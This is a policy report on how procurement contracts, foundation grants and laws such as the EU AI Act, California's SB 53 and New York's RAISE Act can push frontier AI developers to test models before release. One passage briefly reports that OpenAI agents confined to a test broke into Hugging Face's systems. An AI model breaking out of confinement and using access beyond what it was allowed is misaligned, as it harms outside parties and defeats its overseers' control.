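A contract can impose duties on a developer for years after the award. A model that an agency buys today is usually already on public sale, so no condition can change how its developer tested it before release, but a three-year contract can cover the models that come next. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, and at a similar pace a single contract would apply to many releases.

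In acceptance testing, the agency tries the product on delivery and can refuse to pay if it does not meet the contract's terms. This lets the agency check the product directly instead of relying on a report, but by then the developer may have sold the same model to millions of other people.

Agencies often buy AI from an integrator, a company that builds a service on someone else's model. A condition that binds only the integrator achieves little, since only the developer can test a model before its release. The contract therefore needs a "flowdown" term, which requires the integrator to pass the condition on to its suppliers. A small integrator may not be able to get a frontier developer to agree, and would then have to give up the contract or build on a different model.

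An agency's last resort is to stop using the product or end the contract. This threat weakens as the agency builds its work around one model, because leaving becomes expensive and the developer knows it. The threat is more believable if the agency keeps a second supplier ready.

### What the GSA clause requires

GSA wrote the clause, numbered 552.239-7001, mainly to protect government data. As Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only for its own internal work. The clause overrides the supplier's terms of service. GSA planned to add it in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which federal agencies can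 order.

Some of its terms concern safety. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It may also suspend use of the model at any time. Zava adds that the government can test the product as configured for government users, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the necessary tools.

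The right to test helps the government check whether a product works as promised, but it is of limited use for assessing the gravest dangers. Automated tests of the finished product don't involve experts or a copy of the model without safeguards, both of which Anthropic used in its weapons tests. The government can also choose not to test at all.

The clause sets several deadlines for contractors:

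| Event | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|
| A material change weakens safeguards, worsens performance or truthfulness, or increases bias | Notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying the change |
| The contractor commits a material violation of the clause | Notify the contracting officer within 72 hours |
| The contractor replaces a model | Make reasonable efforts to offer the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version or 15 for a minor one |
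| An outside provider withdraws a model | Notify the government within five business days of the provider's notice, and make best efforts to supply the successor |

None of these terms requires a developer to assess a model before releasing it to the public, and Will, Wiley and Zava report no others that do. The closest is the 30-day period for trying out a new model, which protects an agency from a sudden switch. But the new model may have been on public sale for weeks before that period begins.

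As Zava points out, the seven-day rule does not give advance warning either. If an update weakens a filter on 1 March and the contractor notices on 20 March, the notice is due by 27 March, and the agency may have used the weaker version for almost four weeks. The notice must describe how the contractor evaluated the change and what negative effects it found. This would embarrass a contractor that had done no evaluations, but only if it had noticed a change to report. A contractor that never looks for such changes will have nothing to report, so the rule needs to be paired with a duty to look for them.

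The flowdown terms have a similar gap. Will reports that GSA now applies them only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had asked for this during the summer, arguing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That makes sense for data protection, but obligations to assess risk should follow authorship, because a developer might supply a model to an integrator that runs it on its own servers. The developer would never handle the government's data, yet only the developer could have tested the model before release.

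GSA also capped what a contractor can owe for the cost of removing the system if the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings. The cap is 25% of the affected order, or $5 million on a $20 million order. Losing later orders would probably hurt a frontier developer more than paying that amount.

Even these fairly mild terms worried suppliers. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that several parts of the final clause could still make it harder for technology companies to sell to the government. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, complained that she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and wanted requirements that contractors and the public could understand. The word "safety" in the same list is about as vague.

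### A clause that would require assessment before release

A public buyer could use much the same mechanisms to require pre-release assessment, but its lawyers would have to be more exact and specify at least the following.

1. *The models covered.* The duty has to apply to the model underneath the product and to every new model that the developer releases during the contract, including those the government does not buy.
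2. *The deadline.* The work must end before the developer first releases the model to anyone outside the company. A stricter version could set the deadline at the first use inside the company, to cover internal risks as well.
3. *The risks.* The contract should name them, for example help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and covert action by the model itself. A developer asked only for a "safety assessment" could choose the easy subjects.
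4. *The effort.* The developer should test a version without safeguards as well as the version it plans to release, and record how much time, computing and prompting the testers used.
5. *The outside check.* Auditors need material that the public cannot see. Brundage and colleagues list the model's internals, its training, governance records and interviews with staff. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.
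6. *The consequences of a bad result.* Before testing starts, the developer should state which results would lead it to add safeguards, restrict the release or call it off.
7. *The report.* The agency should get the full version before the release, and the public a version without the sensitive details. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they rest on and lapse when those no longer hold, so the developer would have to renew the report after a major change.
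8. *The parties.* The developer has to accept the duty even if it sells through an integrator and never sees government data.
9. *The remedy.* A supplier can put most breaches right late, but nobody can carry out a pre-release test after the release. The agency therefore needs a remedy that does not begin with a chance to correct the fault, such as keeping back a payment or excluding the developer from the next competition.

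The deadline is likely to cause the most argument because it determines most of the cost. In the earlier example, extending assessment from four weeks to ten costs the developer another $84 million, of which $21 million is for staff, computing and testers and $63 million comes from the delay. If the deadline were delivery to the government, the developer could release the model to the public after four weeks and test for six more before delivering the government's copy. It would avoid most of the $63 million, losing only what it would have earned from earlier government sales, so a much smaller contract would persuade it to accept. But the public would have used the model for six weeks before the tests were finished.

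Brundage and colleagues would also have governments require the frontier developers they buy from to carry explicit insurance for AI-related risks. An insurer that expected to pay for an accident would have good reason to read the developer's risk assessment closely, although losses from the largest disasters could exceed the limits of any realistic policy.

### European model clauses and American state contracts

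Unlike GSA's clauses, the European Union's model clauses oblige the supplier to look for risks. Procurement specialists working with the European Commission published an updated set in March 2025, which public bodies can choose to attach to their AI contracts. The version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk follows the Act's requirements. The supplier must set up a risk management system before delivery, identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and test the result. It must also supply documentation, keep logs and make human oversight possible. A lighter version covers other systems.

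But these clauses set the deadline at delivery to the public body, so a developer can comply after releasing its model to everyone else. The supplier also judges the risks largely by how the buyer intends to use the system. A city that buys software for sorting benefit claims would learn whether the software treats applicants fairly, but would be unlikely to learn whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen.

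American states have mostly not yet adopted either set of terms. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari sort the provisions of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah by subject in *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). They classify 77% as boilerplate, 5.3% as transparency, 3.0% as cybersecurity, and 2.4% as fairness and accountability. They describe the sample as "thousands" of contracts in one place and "over 1000" in another.

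These are shares of provisions, not of contracts. If every contract had 100 provisions and five of them concerned transparency, the share would be 5% even though every contract covered the subject. A few contracts with long sections on transparency and many with none could produce the same share. A high share of boilerplate is not alarming in itself, since any contract needs many standard terms on payment, disputes and the like. The figures also include no separate category for testing before release. Kim and Kesari give a better reason for concern. They observe that questions specific to AI rarely come up when states buy it, and that agencies may not ask about bias testing or how a model reaches its decisions.

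A single state contract is also too small to influence a frontier developer. Kim and Kesari put the median value at about $1 million in a separate collection of more than 600 state contracts from 2023. At a 10% profit, a developer would need 360 contracts of that size to make up a $36 million shortfall.

States can get around this by buying together. One state runs the competition and negotiates the terms, and other states and local governments then use the same contract. A single well-written clause on risk assessment could therefore reach many buyers. Kim and Kesari warn that the practice can also lock many governments into the same bad terms, and some of the contracts they studied last a decade or more. They recommend standard clauses for responsible AI, closer review of riskier purchases, and fact sheets that suppliers must provide before a state awards or renews a contract. A fact sheet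 could include the dates when the developer finished its risk assessment and released the model, so that buyers could at least see which came first.

### Reaching the developer's other models

Critics can object that a contract covers the product the government buys, while the danger may come from something else the developer sells. An agency could require careful testing of its own chatbot without affecting what the developer offers to everyone else.

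Supporters reply that most of a developer's products share one underlying model, as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 do. If a government contract leads Anthropic to learn more about what that model can do, customers of both products benefit.

This reply is good for dangerous abilities but weaker for safeguards. Testing the filters on a government version reveals little about a public version with different filters. A developer could also keep selling the government an older, well-tested model while releasing newer ones to the public with less care. The first item in the list above therefore extends to models the government does not buy.

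Such a broad condition may run into legal trouble, especially in Europe. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, conditions must be linked to the subject matter of the contract, and a public body may not require bidders to adopt a general corporate policy on social or environmental responsibility. A rule about every model a developer releases might look like such a policy. American presidents have had more freedom to set company-wide conditions. From 1965 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, an executive order required many federal contractors to follow rules against discrimination throughout the company, even at sites that did no government work.

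Arbel, who also argues for tax credits, proposes a charter that would give procurement benefits to developers that lead on safety. Membership would apply to the developer rather than to a single product, so the government could consider how the company tests all its models. The government could also reward members without barring other companies from bidding. In the scoring example above, ten extra points would let a member charge up to 20% more than an equally good non-member.

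The charter's effect would depend on how the government defined "leading". If it compared developers with one another, a developer might qualify by being slightly more careful than careless rivals, and it would have a reason to keep new testing methods to itself. A fixed standard that any developer could meet would avoid both problems, but someone would have to keep raising it as models improved. Under either definition, the charter would have the least effect on developers that never expected to qualify, and their models may be the ones that most need testing.

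## The case for conditions on philanthropic grants

A foundation can set conditions on a grant without waiting for a legislature to pass a law or for a government to need an AI system. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of work on risks from AI, granted OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, almost nine years before California's law on frontier AI took effect. Supporters of conditional grants see being able to act early as a strong argument, because a young developer needs money more than an established one does and has not yet settled how it will test its models or who can stop a release.

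A funder can also ask for more than a law could, because a law has to suit every company it covers and survive a challenge in court. A funder and a single developer can agree on almost anything, such as interviews with staff, access to a model's internals or a vote on the board.

Foundations can pay for work that has no customers, such as finding out whether a model could help design a pathogen, or repeating another group's test to check the result.

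### What a grant agreement can contain

A grant agreement is usually a contract, so most of a funder's tools are ordinary contract terms. The funder can pay in stages and tie each payment to a milestone, such as delivery of the outside testers' report two weeks before release. It can also require the developer to report regularly and to return the money if it breaks the agreement.

Staged payments are easy to get wrong. In the earlier example, a $40 million grant should cover the $36 million shortfall from ten weeks of testing. Suppose the funder pays $20 million after week 7 and $20 million after week 10. Without the grant, the developer would gain $7 million by stopping at week 7 and lose $20 million by stopping at week 10, so the last three weeks cost it $27 million, which is more than the second payment. The developer therefore takes the first $20 million and releases the model after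 seven weeks.

The funder could avoid this by withholding at least $27 million until the end, or by requiring the developer to return the first payment if it stops early. Withholding money works for a company with plenty of cash. But a small non-profit lab may need the money at the start to hire the testers, and may have nothing left to return if the project fails.

A director who holds a board seat for the funder hears about decisions as they come up and can raise problems that nobody foresaw when they signed the grant agreement. A contract can't easily provide for this. But a director has only one vote and owes loyalty to the organisation, even if a funder arranged the appointment. A funder that wants a particular test done before release should also require it in the contract.

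### American tax rules on grants to companies

American private foundations can make grants to for-profit companies if the money serves a charitable purpose. The tax code then requires "expenditure responsibility". The foundation must look into the company beforehand and get its written promise to spend the money only on the agreed purpose, report on its spending every year and repay anything it misspends. The foundation must also report the grant to the IRS. If it neglects these duties, it owes a tax of 20% of the grant, which rises to 100% if it doesn't correct the problem.

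The law therefore already requires foundations to use two of the tools above, reporting and the return of funds. But these rules concern how the company spends the money. A developer could spend the whole grant on testers, release the model before they finished and still comply, unless the agreement made finishing the tests before release part of the grant's purpose.

The requirement of a charitable purpose also gives foundations a reason to fund tests that would not otherwise happen. If a foundation paid for tests a company was going to run anyway, the grant would mostly benefit the company's shareholders, and the foundation might struggle to defend it as charity.

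Foundations can also make "programme-related investments", which are loans or share purchases made mainly for charitable purposes, with no significant aim of making money. Shares could give a foundation votes in a company that would not offer it a board seat in return for a grant. Public charities, which raise money from a wider range of sources than private foundations, face fewer formal rules but must still ensure their money serves charitable purposes.

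The rules for companies were not an obstacle in 2017 because OpenAI was then a non-profit. It set up its for-profit arm two years later.

### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

When OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed a different arrangement, which it explained in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). It would give $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it chose. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

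Open Philanthropy expected its partnership with OpenAI to matter more than the money. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations most worth getting close to, since both were advancing the state of the art and trying to build AI that would transform society. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be far more influential than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also hoped the grant would make safety research more respectable and a better career for leading researchers.

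Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy would review the partnership informally each year and more thoroughly before deciding whether to renew it. It would ask, among other things, whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did.

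Open Philanthropy's account of the grant lists no duty to assess models before release, milestones, required tests or right to take money back, though the agreement itself may have contained such terms. Because the grant was for general support, OpenAI could spend the money on making its models more capable, which was most of its work at the time. OpenAI had no commercial model to release in 2017, so a testing condition would have had to cover future products.

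Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These close ties probably helped the two organisations agree on the partnership, but also made it harder for outsiders to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement of it.

Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021, the year Daniela and Dario Amodei helped found Anthropic, a competitor. According to the Wikipedia article *Helen Toner*, he invited Toner, a policy researcher, to replace him. When OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment, it mentioned that she had worked at Open Philanthropy. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

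Outsiders know little about what the seat achieved in between. People close to Open Philanthropy have said that it led to improvements they can't describe because of confidentiality, which may be true, but nobody else can check. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model for several months in 2019, while the grant was running, but this doesn't show that Karnofsky or the grant influenced the decision.

Critics have focused on what OpenAI got from the deal besides money. The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman pointed out in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that $30 million was only about 3% of OpenAI's expected endowment. Hoffman reasoned that OpenAI must therefore have wanted something else, most obviously an endorsement from a funder known for its concern about AI risk. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Later critics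 added that the endorsement drew talented people to OpenAI and so helped speed up the race to build more powerful systems.

Defenders reply that OpenAI would have existed anyway and would have turned to investors sooner. In their view, a few years of influence over such an important company was well worth the money. Karnofsky has been more lukewarm. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he was willing to defend OpenAI's record but ranked the grant as neither one of Open Philanthropy's best nor one of its worst.

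The dispute is hard to settle because it depends on what OpenAI would have done without Karnofsky on its board. The case also reveals fairly little about conditional grants. Open Philanthropy took a board seat but attached no public condition about testing, so nobody learned whether OpenAI would have accepted such a condition or kept to it. The clearest lesson is that a grant may secure a board seat only temporarily. By 2023, Open Philanthropy had no further payments to withhold and no lasting claim to the seat.

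### Grants that depend on a review

Some research funders make ethics review a condition of funding. Since 2020, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI has required grant winners to go through an Ethics and Society Review before they receive the funds. The researchers write a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads it and either approves it or asks for changes, sometimes over several rounds.

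Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, and colleagues evaluated the panel's first year in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). The panel considered 41 proposals, six of them for large grants. It went back to the researchers on all six and on 10 of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually approved every project. In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced their project's design, and all respondents were willing to go through it again.

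This is decent evidence that a review can change plans without provoking resentment. But the survey was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%, and people who depend on a panel for funding have some reason not to criticize it. The survey also measured changes to research plans, which may or may not have prevented any harm.

Biosafety rules are older and stricter. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has long required institutions to follow its guidelines on genetically engineered material as a condition of funding. Each institution must set up a biosafety committee with at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution. Scientists need the committee's approval before they start the riskier experiments, but they only have to notify it when they start some of the less risky ones. NIH must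 also approve a few of the most dangerous kinds.

If an institution accepts NIH money for any research of this kind, the guidelines apply to all such research there, including projects NIH doesn't fund. NIH can suspend or end funding if the institution breaks the guidelines. A May 2025 executive order went further for dangerous research on pathogens, directing agencies to write grant terms under which a violation could make an institution ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

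Several of these features would suit AI developers of any size. A foundation could withhold payment until the developer had written down the main risks of its next model and what it would do about them. It could also copy the NIH rule and apply the condition to every model the developer releases during the grant, whoever funds it. This would cover models that a contract for a single product might not.

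Stanford's panel reviews a plan before the work begins, when nobody knows what an AI model will be able to do. An AI developer would need a second review after training, in which reviewers could test a copy of the model before the developer decides whether to release it. The reviewers would also need secure premises and confidentiality agreements, since the results could include trade secrets and instructions for causing harm.

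The threat of losing a grant puts less pressure on frontier AI developers than on universities. A university department can rarely replace a federal grant, and a Stanford researcher can't start a grant-funded project without the money. Frontier developers have investors and customers, and even a large grant is small beside their budgets. Grant conditions are much better suited to academic labs and small non-profit developers. Open Philanthropy has recommended about $2.6 million over three years to buy computing power for a single lab at the University of California, Berkeley. A lab that needed such a grant to train its models would have good reason to accept a review.

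### Paying outsiders to do the testing

A rich developer is hard to influence with grants, so foundations can instead fund the evaluators who test its models. As a condition of the grant, a foundation can require evaluators to publish their methods, report failures as well as successes, and refuse payment from the companies they examine.

Better methods may achieve more than free testing, which in the earlier example extends the assessment only from 4 weeks to 5.3. A faster method also reduces the delay. Suppose it lets testers learn in one week what used to take *k* weeks. After *w* weeks the developer has the equivalent of *kw* weeks of old-style testing, so its net gain is

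*8kw − w²*

and it stops when *w = 4k*, having learned as much as 4*k*² weeks would once have taught it. If *k* is 1.6, the developer tests for 6.4 weeks and gets the equivalent of 10.2. It reaches the ten-week standard without anyone paying it to do so. Society's ideal level of testing would rise too, to the equivalent of 25.6 weeks, so the developer would still stop too early. But a single grant for such a method could help every developer at once.

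In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million of technical research on AI safety, including work on testing. In the same month, Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety. Both programmes covered much more than pre-release assessment, so only part of each sum went towards it.

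In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced a larger programme. It was finalising more than $130 million in grants across biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people, according to *Resilience in the age of AI* by Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the programme. Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate models but did not say how much of the money they would get. The Foundation's job advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, confirms that the programme funds independent testing and stronger industry standards. The Foundation was still looking for the first grant-maker to run that part.

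OpenAI itself has also funded outside alignment research. The money went through a British government body, which OpenAI said had already had experts review a large pool of proposals. Using such an intermediary makes it harder for the company to favour friendly researchers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that critics dismissed a smaller OpenAI programme, $2 million for research on the harms of AI, as "grantwashing". They feared it would give researchers a conflict of interest and leave the largest risks unstudied.

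Funding alone doesn't give an evaluator the access it needs, because only the developer can provide an unreleased model, a version without safeguards or the records of its own tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which four outside groups including METR examine the company's models and safeguards on its premises. A foundation could pay for such groups' staff, but the company would still decide whether to invite them and whether to keep giving them access. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access may also hesitate to criticise that developer.

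### A charity that controls a developer

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, so it does not have to ask the company for access. In 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the control of its original non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the plan, and OpenAI agreed to keep the non-profit in control of a new for-profit company. In October 2025 both attorneys general announced that they would not object to the revised plan, in return for a set of commitments.

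The commitments appear in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025). Those that matter most for risk assessment are these:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
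- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and must ignore the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and see its safety information.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge.
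- The Foundation must warn California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.

This goes well beyond anything in Open Philanthropy's account of its 2017 grant. Karnofsky had one vote, whereas the committee can stop a release. Disputes under California's memorandum also go to a state court, and the memorandum can't end without both sides' written consent. Yet neither set of commitments names the risks OpenAI must test for, sets a minimum level of effort or requires an outside check, though the committee may choose to demand all three.

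There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, accepts this as evidence that OpenAI has complied with that term. The testimony is also the best evidence so far that a charity can change when a frontier model comes out. OpenAI has not said which models were involved or what worried the committee, so it is unclear whether the extra time led to better testing.

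Not For Private Gain is less satisfied with the committee's resources. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The public does not know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to confine agents. A power to halt releases would not have prevented this incident, because the harm happened during testing, before release.

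Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general required the Foundation to have at least one independent director besides Kolter within a year. It met that deadline in September 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy at the time of its grant. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that, even with his appointment, only two of the 11 directors have no seat on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. At least one member of the committee is therefore unlikely to approve releases out of complacency.

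The Foundation has a financial conflict that an ordinary funder does not. It received 26% of OpenAI in the restructuring, so if the company faced the $36 million shortfall in the earlier example, the Foundation's share would be about $9.4 million. The Foundation can order the work without paying the company to accept it, but each delay reduces what it has to give away. The directors' duty to consider only the mission is meant to stop them from weighing that loss, but an outsider can't easily tell whether they weigh it anyway.

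EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 grants at about $41 million, or 0.025% of those holdings. A private foundation of that size would have to pay out roughly $8 billion a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity and has no such minimum. It expects to spend more than $1 billion across its programmes over the year from mid-2026.

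Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both OpenAI's non-profit and its company, testified that the non-profit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objects that this overlooks the non-profit's most important job under the agreements, overseeing the company.

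## The case for legal duties

The OpenAI Foundation can delay a release by OpenAI, but it has no power over Google or Anthropic. A law can bind all three companies. It can also bind developers that have little reason to respond to incentives because they have plenty of cash, sell nothing to the government and want no grant. These developers may also do the least testing.

### One rule for every competitor

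A legal duty removes much of the advantage of skipping tests. In the earlier example, six more weeks of assessment cost the developer $84 million, including $63 million from delay, and brought it $48 million in benefits. Suppose $42 million of the delay cost is business lost to rivals that release first. If the law makes those rivals wait too, the developer keeps that business, and its $36 million loss becomes a $6 million gain.

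A legal duty to test also makes cheating more profitable. If every rival tests for ten weeks, a developer that secretly stops after four has the market to itself for six weeks. The duty therefore needs inspectors and penalties, or honest companies may be worse off than they were without it.

A duty also costs the government little. The buyers' tax credit would cost it $50 million on $500 million of sales. A regulator mainly needs staff, and the state can charge developers for them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York will charge developers in this way. Developers may pass the cost on to their customers, but supporters think it fairer for the makers and users of a risky product to pay for checking it than for taxpayers to.

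Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which proposed the 25% tax credit in 2025, has since asked for binding rules as well. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, signed with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups, ARI (2026) argued that the companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The signatories cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and several whistleblowers' accounts, and asked for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further than Congress.

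### Duties in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, already impose duties on frontier developers. SB 53 is a milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force.

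| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500m in annual revenue | Large frontier developers with more than $500m in annual revenue |
| What the public sees | Summaries of the developer's framework and model reports, where needed to deal with systemic risk | The framework, and a report on each new model by the day of release | A safety plan and transparency reports |
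| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate these models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and prove in another way that it does.

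Under the code, a developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. It must give testers enough time, computing power and access to find out what the model can do. It must define in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and may release the model only if the risk is within that level. It must send a full report to the European Commission's AI Office. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

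The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model from the EU market. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly the separate rules for high-risk systems.

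SB 53 requires less testing and more publication. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and considers assessment results before a release. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments, their results and how far outside assessors were involved. The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help from the model with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control.

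California also requires reports on models that the public can't yet use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office keeps these summaries confidential.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a federal agency that agreed to secrecy terms could override part of the state law.

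Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties. In September 2026, the attorney general's office said it was investigating OpenAI and monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state laws (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it, and signed the changes in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the changes align the law with California's and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum fines to a tenth. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days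 for most incidents in California. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that the law gives private citizens no new right to sue.

### A set standard or the developer's own plan

Only the European rules come close to requiring a thorough assessment. Together with the code, they cover the serious risks, the testers' effort, outside checks, timing and the release decision. Their main weakness is that the developer decides which risks are acceptable, so a permissive company could set a lenient standard. The Commission can challenge that decision, but would need the expertise to do so.

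California mostly requires developers to publish a plan and follow it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that an earlier draft "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans", and the final text doesn't either. A developer has to describe how it "approaches" the use of outside assessors, but it need not hire any. The legislature considered requiring independent audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement, according to the committee. New York's final law doesn't require audits either, though the state's financial regulator could use its new powers to ask for more detailed assessments.

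SB 53 makes a developer's plan enforceable, because a developer that breaks its plan can be fined. The tax credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation had no such penalty. But enforceable plans give developers a reason to promise little. A developer that promises ten weeks of testing and stops after seven has broken the law, while one that promises two weeks and does three has obeyed it. A developer can also lower its promises if it publishes the new plan and a justification within 30 days. The public might therefore learn of a weaker standard only after the developer has released a model under it.

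Vague plans also cause disputes. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by writing its framework more clearly, but it had little legal incentive to do so.

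### How much testing the fines can buy

In the example, the developer's net gain from *e* weeks of testing is *8e − e²*, which equals *16 − (e − 4)²*. Going beyond the four weeks it would choose for itself therefore costs it

*D = (e − 4)²*

in millions of dollars. A fine of $1 million that the developer is certain to pay makes five weeks worthwhile, and a one-in-four chance of the same fine makes only four and a half weeks worthwhile. To enforce ten weeks with fines of $1 million, California would have to prove 36 separate violations, even if it always caught the offender.

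The European maximum is far larger for a big company. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of $600 million, so a 6% chance of paying it would cover the $36 million shortfall. However, regulators rarely start with the maximum. An order to withdraw a model from the EU could cost more than either fine.

Developers may also obey a safety law for reasons other than the fine. A company that wants government contracts or a stock market listing has good reason to avoid a public finding that it broke the law, even if the fine is trivial.

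### Signs of a change in what developers publish

There is little good evidence so far that these duties have changed the assessments developers publish. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though it found their reporting inconsistent. A longer system card in 2026 could be the result of the law or, just as plausibly, of a more dangerous model.

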